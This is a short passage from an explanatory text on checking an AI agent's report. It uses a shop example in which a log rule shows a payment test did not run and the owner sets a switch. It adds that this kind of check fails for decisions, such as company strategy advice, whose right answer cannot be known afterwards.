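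Someone must also decide what the right action was, and the other stopping points can help with this. In the shop, a fixed rule applied to the log shows that the payment test did not run, and the owner's instructions determine where the switch should be set in that case. The owner then reads the report and sets the switch, and no model has to judge whether the owner understood it. This doesn't work when nobody can say afterwards what the right decision would have been, as with advice on a company's strategy. A developer can then show little more than that readers understand the advice as intended.
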